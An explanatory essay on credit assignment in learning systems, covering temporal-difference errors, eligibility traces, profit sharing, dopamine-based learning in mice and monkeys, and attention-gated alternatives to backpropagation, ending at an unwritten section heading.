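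Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose adjusting the contrast takes one extra step and γ is 0.99. Once the system has looked at the eyes, naming the person immediately is worth 0.9, and adjusting the contrast first is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The difference of 0.009 creates some pressure to drop the adjustment, though less than a fifth of the pressure from the 0.05 penalty considered earlier. Like that penalty, discounting can discourage a step that helps only a little.

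### The temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference (TD) learning changes predictions before the final outcome arrives, by comparing each prediction with the next one. After every step, the learner computes

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is its estimate of a state's value and r is any reward received on that step. This δ is the TD error. The learner then adds αδ to its estimate for the current state, where α is the step size.

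In the original photograph example, with no discounting, the value is 0.7 at the start and 0.9 once the system has looked at the eyes. If the estimates are accurate, looking at the eyes produces an error of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is its contribution compared with what the system usually does. Adjusting the contrast afterwards produces an error of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. When the reward arrives, the error is 0.1 for a right name and −0.9 for a wrong one. These errors average to zero because right names are nine times as common.

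With accurate values, a useful operation therefore receives credit immediately, before any later idle operation happens. But a new learner does not have accurate values. If all its estimates start at 0, they stay at 0 until the reward arrives, and the simplest TD method then changes only the estimate for the last step.

### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace lets one error change the estimates for earlier steps too. It is a fading record of recent activity, and the learner keeps one for each state or operation. The method TD(λ) uses a second number between 0 and 1, λ, to set how quickly the traces fade. On each step, the learner

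1. multiplies every trace by γλ;
2. adds 1 to the trace of the current state or operation;
3. computes the TD error δ;
4. changes every estimate by α × δ × its trace.

Suppose the system looks at the eyes, adjusts the contrast, crops the background and then gets a reward of 1 for the right name. Adjusting the contrast and cropping make no difference to the result. For simplicity, the name follows automatically and needs no estimate. The discount is 1, λ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Every estimate starts at 0, so the only error is 1, at the end.

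| Operation | Trace when the reward arrives | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the eyes (useful) | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Adjust the contrast (idle) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Crop the background (idle) | 1 | 0.1 |

The useful operation gains the least, a quarter as much as the idle operation at the end. A trace records how recently and how often an operation was used, and the calculation does not measure whether the operation helped reach the goal.

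The same TD(λ) updates can also be interpreted as moving each estimate towards a weighted average of predictions made at different later moments. For looking at the eyes, this average is half the estimate for the next operation, plus a quarter of the estimate for the one after that, plus a quarter of the actual reward. Both estimates are still 0, so the target is 0.25 and the update is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, as in the table. The useful operation gains little because three quarters of the weight in its target is on estimates that have not been learned yet.

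Repetition can distort credit further. If the system looks at the eyes and then adjusts the contrast three times, the adjustment's trace reaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while the trace for looking at the eyes falls to 0.125, so the adjustment gains 14 times as much credit. Traces that add up this way are called accumulating traces. A replacing trace resets to 1 at each repetition instead of increasing by 1, which would reduce the ratio to 8.

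Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, found that the simple averaging method corresponding to accumulating traces was biased, while the one corresponding to replacing traces was not. For example, suppose an episode stays in one state for another step with probability 0.5 each time, so that it lasts two steps on average. A learner that sees one episode and averages the remaining steps over every visit to the state will estimate 1.5 on average, while one that counts only from the first visit will estimate 2 on average, which is correct. Singh and Sutton also found that replacing traces gave a lower average squared error in the long run. Replacing traces remove the effect of frequency, but a recent idle operation still gets more credit than an earlier useful one.

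### What repeated experience corrects

If the same three operations always lead to a right name, TD(λ) gradually removes the effect of recency. The next table continues the worked example with the estimate for each operation.

| Operation | After 1 episode | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the eyes | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Adjust the contrast | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
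| Crop the background | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The choice of λ affects how long this takes. When λ is 0, there are no traces, and looking at the eyes gains nothing until the third episode and reaches only 0.07 after ten. When λ is 1, the traces do not fade, and all three operations reach 0.65 after ten episodes.

All three estimates end at 1, so the idle operations now look as good as the useful one. The estimates are correct, because the reward always follows. To tell the operations apart, the learner still has to compare each with its alternatives, and its record of the state must include where it has looked.

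An idle operation can also gain credit by coming before the useful one. Suppose the system first decides whether to adjust the contrast and then, by habit, looks at the eyes 80% of the time if it made the adjustment and 20% of the time if it didn't. The state after an adjustment has a true value of 0.82, because the system will probably go on to look at the eyes, and the state without one has a true value of 0.58. If the state before the decision is worth 0.7, the adjustment produces a TD error of 0.12. The adjustment doesn't help recognition itself, but it acts as a cue for looking at the eyes, which does. Once the system has learned to look at the eyes every time, both states are worth 0.9 and the adjustment stops gaining credit. On average, it keeps the strength it has gained by then.

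Chance also affects later choices more than earlier ones. Many learners, called actor-critic methods, use TD errors and traces to change the policy as well as the value estimates. Even with perfect value estimates, the final TD error has a typical size of 0.3, because one name in ten is still wrong. With λ at 0.5, the update to the choice just before the reward includes all of that noise, and the update to a choice two steps earlier includes a quarter of it. The drift described earlier is therefore largest for idle operations near the end.

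Traces are also limited to the current episode. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) gives the example of an agent that collects a key, opens a door and finds an unexpected reward. One-step TD learning updates only the state in which the door opened, while traces also update the earlier steps, including picking up the key. Neither updates other routes to the same reward, such as collecting a spare key. The paper's method replaces the current episode's trace with an estimate of the average trace that leads to the current state, so one reward can update all the usual routes. An idle operation that usually comes before that state is part of the average, so it gets credit as well.

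### Detours

Loops are a special case because the record of the episode shows which operations were useless. Researchers in Japan studied loops in profit sharing, a method that stores no predictions of future reward. The learner remembers each rule it used, where a rule is a situation paired with the action taken there. When the reward arrives, the last rule gets a share f₀, the one before it gets f₁, and so on back to the start of the episode.

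If the learner meets the same situation twice and acts differently the second time, the steps in between form a detour. A rule is ineffective if it occurs only on detours. *Experience-based Reinforcement Learning to Acquire Effective Behavior in a Multi-agent Domain* (Arai, Sycara and Payne) describes an agent that twice goes left from one position and comes back, then goes right from it towards the goal. If every step gets an equal share of the reward, going left earns two shares and going right earns one, so the agent learns to loop.

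Giving earlier steps smaller shares of the credit helps only if the shares shrink fast enough. Suppose the agent makes two more moves after going right. If each share is 0.9 times the next one, going right gets 0.81 and going left gets 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ = 1.19. If each share is half the next one, going right gets 0.25 and going left gets 0.08.

Miyazaki, Yamamura and Kobayashi found the general condition in 1994. Uemura, Tatsumi and Kitamura (2003), in *The consideration of the reinforcement function for Profit Sharing*, state it as

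L × (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁ + … + f_W) < fᵢ₋₁, for every i from 1 to W.

Here W is the number of actions in the episode and L is the largest number of effective rules that compete in any one situation. The number of available actions is always a safe choice for L. The condition makes each share larger than L times the sum of all the earlier shares. A learner might go round a loop many times before leaving it, so the rule that leaves the loop must receive more credit than all the laps combined. The factor L is needed because, over many episodes, several good exits may split the credit while a single bad action receives its share every time.

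*Hierarchical Modular Reinforcement Learning Method and Knowledge Acquisition of State-Action Rule* (Ichimura and Igaue, 2013) meets the condition by dividing the share by a fixed number M at each earlier step, with M at least L + 1. All the earlier shares then add up to less than fᵢ₋₁/(M − 1), which is at most fᵢ₋₁/L.

In long episodes, this guarantee leaves early steps with very little credit. Uemura and colleagues tested a maze with four possible actions and a shortest path of 14 steps, and divided the credit by four at each step back from the reward. The first move on that path gets about one 67-millionth of the credit that the last one gets. When they tripled the maze's length and width, the standard method showed no clear learning. Their alternative reduces credit only for the choice that starts a detour and gives equal credit to the steps between such choices, because a learner already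 on a detour still has to learn how to get off it. In the larger maze, it reached 90% of its final performance after about 45,600 actions.

Arai and colleagues instead delete a loop from the agent's memory of the episode as soon as the agent returns to an earlier position, so nothing on the loop is left to strengthen. In *Rationality of Profit Sharing Based on Expected Value*, Matsui and Ohwada (2008) argue that the 1994 condition is too strict because it protects against the worst possible case, and they analyse the average case.

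The condition suppresses only those idle operations that bring the learner back to a situation it recognises. Suppose the photograph system has looked at the eyes and adjusts the contrast 80% of the time before naming the person, and that each earlier step gets a third of the next one's credit. The adjustment is a detour if it leaves the system's record unchanged. It then gets an average credit of 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27 per successful episode, while naming the person in that same situation gets 1.

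If the record includes the adjustment, adjusting puts the system in a new situation and there is no detour. In the situation before the adjustment, adjusting still earns 0.27, but naming the person at once earns only 0.2, because the system does so in just 20% of cases. The idle habit therefore stays ahead of naming the person at once. The more detailed record makes the problem worse here, although it helps a learner that compares action values.

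### Traces in synapses

Animals also have to connect a reward with activity that has already ended. One proposed mechanism is a three-factor learning rule. The first two factors are activity in the cell that sends a signal across a synapse and activity in the cell that receives it. Together they leave a temporary trace at that synapse. The third factor is a signal that reaches many synapses at once, such as a release of the chemical dopamine. In a simple version,

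change in strength = learning rate × trace × third factor.

This has the same form as the last step of TD(λ), with dopamine in place of the TD error. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s support the comparison. Dopamine neurons at first responded to unexpected juice. After training, they responded to the earliest reliable cue for the juice instead, and their activity dropped if the juice did not come.

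*A Computational Model of Behavioral Adaptation to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* (Clymer and Namjoshi, 2023) simulates a variant in which the trace is a temporary increase in the synapse's strength. The increase is Δmax × (1 − τ/T), where Δmax is the largest possible increase, τ is the delay between the two cells' activity and T is the longest delay that still counts. If Δmax is 10 and τ is half of T, the synapse gains 5. This gain fades unless a reward signal stops the decay and makes some of the gain permanent.

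The same reward signal also strengthens any other synapse with a fresh trace, whether or not that synapse helped earn the reward. Clymer and Namjoshi note that the model's settings determine how prone the simulated animal is to superstition. If traces decayed more slowly, a reward could strengthen earlier causes, but more irrelevant activity would also remain eligible. The exact shape of the rule may matter less. In an early version, Clymer and Namjoshi accidentally reversed the slope, so that longer delays produced larger gains, and the model still learned.

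### Dopamine tied to one movement

Researchers have tested directly whether dopamine strengthens the behaviour that comes before it. The 2023 review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to poke their noses into a port or press a lever to trigger their own dopamine neurons. Some continued even when doing so also gave them a foot shock. These tasks involve a specific device in a fixed place, which makes it hard to see what happens to the rest of an animal's behaviour.

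Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, avoided this by rewarding a movement wherever the mouse made it. A wireless sensor recorded each mouse as it explored an open box, and software sorted its spontaneous movements into about 35 types. Whenever the mouse made the type of movement the researchers had chosen as the target, a laser activated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, causing a dopamine release similar to the one that follows a sip of sugar water. The experiment used fifteen mice whose dopamine neurons responded to the light and ten control mice whose neurons did not.

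The target movement became clearly more common after only 10 to 15 stimulations. Movements that resembled it also increased, although they did not trigger the laser, and very different movements became rarer. Movements that tended to come shortly before the target increased too. Tang and colleagues found that transitions between movements strengthened early if they were common in the 1.2 seconds before the stimulation and during it, but not if they were common afterwards. Similarity and timing together predicted changes in a movement's frequency better than either did alone.

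The laser fired after the wrong movement only about once in 98,000 triggers, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain this pattern. Across three sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, many of the similar movements became less frequent again and the target came to dominate. When the researchers switched the laser to a different movement, the mice went through the same process with the new target, and the old one fell back to its original frequency.

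The early increases are a clear case of misplaced credit, since the extra movements did nothing to trigger the dopamine. These movements later declined, which shows that the mice could correct much of the error with more experience. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements become more frequent together because they activate overlapping groups of neurons. If so, part of the spread of credit resembles the effect of shared parameters in an artificial learner, and the rest comes from timing.

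In a second experiment, mice had to make two movements in order, with any amount of time and any other behaviour in between. Fourteen of fifteen mice learned the sequence. Those that had naturally made the two movements close together learned faster, while the slow learners often improved suddenly once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. In these slower mice, the second movement became precise before the first, which became precise only once it had started to occur within a few seconds of the dopamine. This fits a short eligibility trace, which can credit a distant cause only after the animal's behaviour has brought that cause closer to the reward.

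The open box allowed a narrower range of behaviour than natural surroundings would, and laser stimulation differs from a natural reward. Tang and colleagues therefore expect the width of the time window and the speed of refinement to vary with conditions.

### Superstition in pigeons

A much older experiment appeared to show misplaced credit that did not correct itself. In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, did it more often as a result, and was therefore more likely to be doing it when food arrived again.

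This is the same process as lock-in when every outcome earns a reward, and a learner with eligibility traces and no baseline would be prone to it. If this explanation is right, different birds should settle on different habits, depending on chance, and whatever a bird was doing when food first arrived should tend to persist. But Skinner did not check these predictions in detail.

In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Soon after food, the birds performed "interim" activities, such as turning or moving along the wall, which varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, they switched to a "terminal" response, which for most birds was pecking. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when food arrived. By Skinner's account that habit should have grown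 stronger, but pecking replaced it.

Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that when food arrives regularly, pigeons show behaviour they are already inclined to show when they expect to eat, and other behaviour when food is unlikely. Accidental strengthening may still explain some individual habits, but it does not explain why the birds converged on pecking or why pecking displaced the behaviour that had coincided with food. The mouse experiment is better evidence for misplaced credit, because the researchers chose different target movements for different animals and could measure which other movements increased alongside each target.

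### Linking a reward to the choice that caused it

Primates also seem to have a way to assign credit that depends less on recency. In 2010 Mark Walton and colleagues studied macaques that repeatedly chose among three pictures, each with its own changing chance of reward. Some of the monkeys had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes.

When a healthy monkey has chosen picture A several times and then gets a reward for trying picture B, it becomes more likely to choose B again. In the monkeys with damage, some of the credit went to A, and this effect was stronger the longer they had been choosing A. They still learned from rewards, but they linked each reward to their recent choices in general. An accumulating trace would produce the same mistake if the learner had no other way to identify the choice that earned the reward.

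Later work has made the location less certain. Walton's team removed tissue surgically, which can also cut nerve fibres passing through the area to other regions. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues used a toxin that kills cells but spares those fibres, and found that monkeys with orbitofrontal damage could still switch normally when the rewarded choice changed. Their 2017 study suggested that a neighbouring area, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, is important for learning how likely each choice is to bring a reward. The behaviour Walton's team observed is still informative about credit assignment, even if damage to a different area or to passing fibres caused it.

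In 2017 Wael Asaad and colleagues looked for the information such a link would require. They recorded neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, while two macaques learned which earlier cues mattered for the outcome. When feedback arrived, the neurons' activity reflected both the relevant cue and the result. This activity was most stable early in learning, when the monkeys most needed to work out what had caused the reward. It was much weaker or absent when the task did not require assigning credit to those cues. Recordings alone cannot show that the monkeys used this information to learn.

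Stimulating a brain region can test whether it affects learning. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning is causally supported by Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum* reports that electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, on rewarded trials made subjects perform worse around gains and had no consistent effect around losses. The paper's explanation is that stimulation interfered with credit for the visual features that led to a reward. But the estimated effect around losses was also negative, and finding a clear effect in only one condition does not by itself show that the two conditions differ.

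## Credit inside a network: which units caused the answer

Linking a reward to the right choice doesn't show which parts of the learner produced that choice. Suppose the photograph system is a neural network that has just given the right name. The photograph sets the activity of the first layer of units, each later layer responds to the one before it, and the last layer has one unit for each name. The units in the layers in between are called hidden units. Every connection between units has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next, and the network learns by changing these weights.

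Units in a network's early layers are several connections away from the result. Wang and Halassa point out that the same is true of sensory neurons in the brain. For learning to strengthen only the sensory connections that led to an action, information about which action the motor cortex chose must reach those connections.

### One reward signal for every unit

The simplest method sends the same reward signal to every unit. Williams's policy-gradient rule can work this way if a separate random draw determines whether each hidden unit is active or silent. The average weight change is correct in a network of any size, but noise becomes a bigger problem as the network grows.

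Suppose N hidden units each detect a different part of the face, and each is active at random half the time. The chance of naming the face correctly is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the fraction of units that are active, so it ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Each active unit adds 0.4/N to that chance. At a learning rate of 1, a unit's log-odds of being active therefore rise by an average of 0.25 × 0.4/N = 0.1/N per episode. This average shrinks as N grows, but with a baseline of 0.7 the standard deviation of each unit's change stays near 0.23, because the reward also depends on luck and on all the other units.

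The last column of the table shows how many episodes the learner must average over before the random error in a unit's change is as small as the average change.

| Hidden units | Average change per unit | Random variation | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 520 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 52,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.23 | 5.25 million |

Ten times as many units require a hundred times as many episodes. With 100 units and no averaging, a unit's log-odds would take about 1,000 episodes to rise by 1, and by then random changes would typically have moved them by about 7.

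Rombouts (2015), in *Biologically Plausible Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same explanation in general terms: one unit's behaviour correlates less with the overall reward as the network grows. Adding idle units doesn't alter the average change in the useful ones, but each idle unit adds its own random drift.

### A separate signal for each unit

Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, avoids this problem by using the network's own connections. It calculates a derivative for each unit, which measures how much a small change in that unit's activity would change the output. The calculation starts with an error signal at the output and works back one layer at a time:

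error signal of a unit = slope × sum of (weight × error signal) over the units it feeds

change in an incoming weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The slope measures how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. For a common type of unit, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. Rombouts notes that the number of operations in the whole calculation grows in proportion to the number of weights, while a naive calculation of the same derivatives would require a number that grows with the square of the number of weights.

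Suppose the N face detectors now pass on graded activity instead of making random choices, and each has a weight of 0.4/N to the output. Backpropagation computes each unit's influence from that weight instead of estimating it from rewards. The reward is still noisy because the system can guess right or wrong by luck, but this noise scales or reverses the changes to all the units together. It doesn't affect each unit's share of the credit, so adding units doesn't increase the number of episodes the learner needs.

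### Accurate credit for an idle action

Backpropagation divides whatever signal it receives at the output. Suppose the output is the decision to adjust the contrast, and two hidden units influence it. One responds to dark photographs and has a weight of 0.8, while the other responds to glare and has a weight of 0.2. Both are active, and the probability of adjusting the contrast is 0.5. The system adjusts it and then gives the right name.

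With a baseline of 0.7, the policy-gradient rule sends a signal of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the output. Backpropagation passes 0.12 to the darkness unit and 0.03 to the glare unit. This split is accurate because the darkness unit had four times as much influence on the decision. But the decision made no difference to the name, so neither unit should get any credit.

As before, this error averages out if the system chooses the adjustment independently of looking at the eyes. If the learner instead pools all its photographs, as in the earlier example, the output signal averages 0.06 per episode, and backpropagation passes on 0.048 and 0.012. Dividing credit among the units better would not help, because the error is already in the signal that reaches the output.

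### Feedback from the chosen answer

It is hard to see how a brain could carry out backpropagation. Rombouts lists several obstacles, including that the standard version needs a teacher to supply the correct answer, and that no known mechanism carries a separate error signal to each neuron through several layers. The basic method also needs forward and backward connections of matching strength, which Wang and Halassa say not all brain circuits have.

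Roelfsema and Van Ooyen (2005), in *Attention-gated reinforcement learning of internal representations for classification*, proposed a compromise called AGREL. It broadcasts one reward signal to the whole network but uses feedback from the chosen answer to limit which connections can change. Each attempt has four steps:

1. Activity passes forward through the network, and the output units compete until one wins, partly by chance.
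2. The winning unit sends activity back through feedback connections, and the units that had the most influence on it receive the most feedback.
3. The reward arrives, and every unit receives the same signal δ, the difference between the actual and the expected reward.
4. Each connection changes according to δ, the feedback, and the activity of the units it joins.

Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema, in *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation*, write the rule for deeper networks as

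change in weight = learning rate × δ × feedback × slope × activity of the sending unit.

"Attention" refers to a similar effect in the brain. When an animal chooses an action, sensory neurons that provided input to that action become more active.

Suppose one hidden unit responds to the eyes and another to the background, and their weights to the winning name are 0.8 and 0. Both units have an activity of 1, so the predicted reward is 0.8. The name is right, so the reward is 1 and δ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If each hidden unit has one active input and the learning rate is 1, the eye unit's incoming weight rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the background unit's does not change. Without the feedback factor, both would rise by 0.2.

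The background unit still gets some credit. Its weight to the chosen name rises by 0.2, as does the eye unit's, because both units were active. Backpropagation would do the same, since a larger weight from either unit would have brought the prediction closer to the reward. The background unit will receive a little feedback the next time this name is chosen. However, if the background is unrelated to the right answer, the new weight makes predictions too high whenever the background unit is active. Rewards then fall short of predictions more often, which pushes the weight back down.

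As with backpropagation, the feedback can only identify the units behind the chosen action, not whether that action caused the reward. Rombouts extended AGREL to networks that choose several actions at once, such as one for each hand, and receive a single reward for the combination. The extended version learned significantly better than REINFORCE. But if only the left hand's movement affected the reward, the action chosen for the right hand would still send feedback to the units behind it, and the same δ would change their connections.

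### What attention-gated learning reproduced

Roelfsema and Van Ooyen found that on classification tasks, AGREL was as efficient as supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answers. Rombouts reports that it outperformed REINFORCE and that its weight changes match those of backpropagation on average. The original version assumed that the expected reward for an answer equals the network's probability of choosing it, which is not true in general. Later versions learn the expected reward directly.

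AGREL also reproduced changes recorded in animals' neurons during two categorization tasks. *The attention-gated reinforcement learning model can explain experimentally observed changes* (Watling, Geerts and colleagues, 2009) added a task in which monkeys sorted 12 directions of moving dots into two arbitrary categories. After training, neurons in part of the monkeys' parietal cortex responded selectively to one category or the other, and AGREL's hidden units became similarly selective.

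Watling and colleagues then removed the feedback connections. Without them, the network generally performed much worse, and its hidden units no longer changed as the animals' neurons had. It could still solve some tasks, depending on their complexity, but took far longer. This is what one would expect from a broadcast reward, which gives each unit a signal that is right on average but very noisy.

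In *A learning rule that explains how rewards teach attention*, Rombouts, Bohte and colleagues combined the feedback with synaptic traces to handle delayed rewards. In their model, AuGMEnT, an active connection can form a longer-lasting tag only if it helped select an action, and a later reward signal changes the tagged connections. They trained the model on a task also given to monkeys. Six colours had a fixed order, and the monkeys had to watch whichever of two moving patterns had the higher-ranked colour. Like the monkeys, the network learned the order from pairs of colours and applied it to pairs it had not seen.

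The tags fade like eligibility traces, so they also give more credit to recent choices. The feedback keeps credit away from units that influenced none of the choices, but it does not correct this bias towards recent ones.

### Deeper networks and recent work

The original AGREL had one hidden layer. *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018) extended it to several, with feedback passing only through units that were active in the forward pass. Pozzi and colleagues then developed BrainProp, a version with up to eight hidden layers.

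The paper compares BrainProp with backpropagation using three classes. Suppose the network picks the first class but the second is correct. Backpropagation uses the correct answer, so it raises the second output and lowers the other two. BrainProp receives only a signal that its choice was wrong, so it lowers only the first. If it tried each class once before changing any weights, the combined change would equal backpropagation's. In practice, it picked the highest-scoring class in 98% of cases and otherwise chose at random, favoring classes with higher scores.

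The next table gives the results for the deeper networks, averaged over ten runs. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Image set | Classes | BrainProp | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 88.9% after 105 epochs | 88.5% after 97 epochs |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 59.6% after 218 epochs | 63.4% after 101 epochs |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 47.5% after 328 epochs | 47.4% after 101 epochs |

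Pozzi and colleagues describe BrainProp as equivalent to backpropagation in accuracy and 1 to 3.5 times slower to train. That is a little generous, since BrainProp was almost four percentage points less accurate on CIFAR100. On the same images, a smaller network in which each unit had its own local connections took 229 epochs to train with BrainProp, compared with 43 with backpropagation. Even so, these results show that a network can divide credit well across many layers using a single reward signal and feedback from one output.

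They do not test idle actions, because the network's only action is to name the class, and the reward always depends on it. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) noted other limits: the method handles only one chosen action at a time, and it does not explain how forward and feedback weights come to match or how the two signals stay coordinated in time. Pozzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching weights emerged during learning and the method tolerated delays.

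Wang and Halassa explain that the striatum, a region deep in the brain, quickly clears the dopamine that signals reward, which helps prevent it from also strengthening the next response. The cortex clears dopamine more slowly, perhaps too slowly for this kind of learning. If so, the reward signal could be mistimed even if feedback selects the right cortical connections.

Engineers have since used the method outside neuroscience. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) adapts the deeper version of AGREL to a network whose units communicate in brief pulses. It compares this with Banditron, a simpler method that changes only the final layer and so does not need to assign credit to hidden units.

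Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, returned to broadcasting with a more detailed signal. Every hidden layer receives a list of errors, one for each possible answer. If the network gives three names probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second is right, the errors are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. In a network with perfect predictions, these errors would be uncorrelated with the activity of any hidden unit. Each layer therefore estimates the correlations that remain and changes its weights to reduce them.

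On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the method worked substantially better than earlier broadcast methods, though Uzun and colleagues do not claim that it outperforms backpropagation. Its updates pointed in broadly the same direction as backpropagation's throughout training. The method requires the correct answer, which a learner with only a reward does not have. It also does not use the weights between a hidden unit and the output, so a unit with no influence on the answer can still change if its activity correlates with the errors.

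According to the survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), backpropagation remains the standard method in deep learning, and researchers have not yet established which credit assignment mechanisms the brain uses.

### Faces in which only two features mattered

Researchers can look for structural credit assignment in an animal by rewarding it for using some features of an image and checking what happens to neurons that respond to the other features. Sigala and Logothetis (2002), in *Visual categorization shapes feature selectivity in the primate temporal cortex*, trained macaques to sort simple drawings of faces and fish into two categories by pulling one of two levers. The faces varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. Only the two eye features were diagnostic, meaning they helped determine the category.

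While the monkeys did the task, the researchers recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to represent visual objects. They analyzed 96 neurons that responded to the images. For each feature, they compared a neuron's responses to the values that excited it most and least. The difference was larger for diagnostic features, so the neurons distinguished high eyes from low eyes more sharply than long noses from short ones.

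The nose was in every picture that earned a reward, but its length did not determine the correct lever. *Learning to attend* (Szabo, Deco and colleagues, 2006) showed how a simple reward-based rule could produce the difference. Its simulated network has 1,000 neurons in a visual area and 650 in a category area. After a reward, a connection strengthens if both of its neurons were active and weakens if only the sending neuron was. After an error, the connection weakens if both were active.

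Suppose the left lever is always correct for faces with high eyes, and long noses are equally common in both categories. Every correct response to a face with high eyes strengthens the connection from "high eyes" to "left". A correct response to a face with a long nose strengthens the connection from "long nose" to "left" half the time and weakens it the other half. The network therefore links eye height to the levers but forms no consistent link for nose length. The category neurons then send activity back to the visual neurons that represent the eyes, which sharpens those visual neurons' responses.

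In this model, learning changes only the connections between the two areas. The recordings could therefore reflect feedback during the task rather than lasting changes within the visual area, so they do not show that rewards strengthened the early neurons themselves. The generality of the effect is also in doubt. De Baene, Ons and Wagemans (2008) judged in *Effects of Category Learning on the Stimulus Selectivity* that earlier studies of category learning in this brain area had weak designs and conflicting results, so they recorded neurons both before and after training.

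### Learning from stimuli that people did not notice

In people, a reward can strengthen the processing of an irrelevant feature if the feature is too faint to notice. Seitz and Watanabe's *A unified model for perceptual learning* describes a 2001 experiment in which volunteers watched a stream of letters and reported the two white ones among the black. Dots surrounded the letters, but their motion had nothing to do with the letters. Only 5% of the dots moved in a common direction, which stayed the same for each person throughout training, and the rest moved at random.

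Before and after training, the volunteers watched moving dots, some of which moved together in one of eight directions, and chose the matching arrow. When 5% of the dots moved together, they did no better than chance in either test. When 10% did, they improved after training on the direction they had been exposed to and on similar directions. The improvement was probably a real gain in sensitivity, because a habit of picking a familiar arrow should have raised the scores at 5% too.

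In 2003 Seitz and Watanabe tested whether exposure alone was enough. They showed four faint directions of motion equally often, but one always appeared just before the target letters and overlapped with them. People improved only on that direction, and again only when 10% of the dots moved together. Kim, Ling and colleagues (2015), in *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning*, report that learning also depended on the person recognising the target. They suggest that recognition produces an internal reward, which strengthens whatever visual signals are present at the time. The motion did not help anyone identify a letter, so this would be a case of misplaced credit.

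An internal reward is hard to measure, so a 2009 study used water instead. Volunteers who had gone without food and water received occasional drops of water while faint patterns appeared to one eye. Flashing images shown to the other eye made the patterns invisible, and the volunteers had no task to do. They still became better at seeing the patterns that had appeared with water.

Later experiments varied how often the reward came with each of three line orientations. In one version people only watched, and in the other they pressed a key to try to get a drink.

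| Chance of reward | People who only watched | People who pressed a key |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Improved | Improved |
| 50% | Improved | No improvement |
| 20% | No significant change | No improvement |

For the people who only watched, the background rate of reward was also 50%, so the middle orientation did not help them predict when a drink was coming. They improved on it anyway, as a learner with no baseline would. A learner with no baseline should also improve a little on the 20% orientation, but the effect may have been too small to detect. The people who pressed a key improved only on the orientation that predicted a higher chance of reward than usual, which is closer to learning with a baseline. Kim and colleagues conclude that there are two mechanisms, an automatic one that responds to timing and a goal-directed one that can override it.

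Seitz and Watanabe propose that success releases a diffuse reinforcement signal, which improves sensitivity to any feature present at the right moment. They cite animal experiments in which researchers paired a tone with stimulation of areas that release dopamine or acetylcholine, and the auditory cortex came to represent that tone more strongly. *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates* provides similar evidence for vision in monkeys.

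This account has to explain why earlier studies found little or no learning of irrelevant features people could easily see. Seitz and Watanabe argue that those features did not coincide consistently with the targets. In one study, each line orientation could appear with either of the brightness levels people were judging. But *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations* found no learning about redundant icons even though they appeared with reward as often as the icons people attended to. That result weakens the argument, although the study measured learned responses rather than visual sensitivity, and participants were told which side of the display to attend to.

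Roelfsema, Van Ooyen and Watanabe (2010), in *Perceptual learning rules based on reinforcers and attention*, explain both sets of results by proposing that a reward makes changes possible throughout the visual system, while attention suppresses them for irrelevant features. Attention does not suppress changes for a feature too faint to notice, so the reward can strengthen it. In the original AGREL, by contrast, a connection changes only if it receives feedback from the chosen answer. A strict version of that rule would predict no learning of the motion, because the motion did not influence which letters people reported.

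Learning appears to depend on the strength of the irrelevant signal in the way this account predicts. *Roles of attention and reward in perceptual learning* (Rutgers, 2010), a summary of a talk, reports that learning occurred only when the feature was just too weak for people to detect. Nishina, Seitz and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of spatial distance to the task stimulus on task-irrelevant perceptual learning*, found the same kind of learning for stationary striped patterns, with gains that shrank with distance from the task. A reinforcement signal that reached every part of the visual system equally would not by itself produce this difference.

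## Rewarding subtasks for their own results or for the final goal

One way to keep a shared reward from strengthening the wrong parts of a system is to give each part a smaller goal and reward it for reaching that goal. The parts then learn faster, but a part can become very good at something that doesn't help the whole system.

### Charles and the radios

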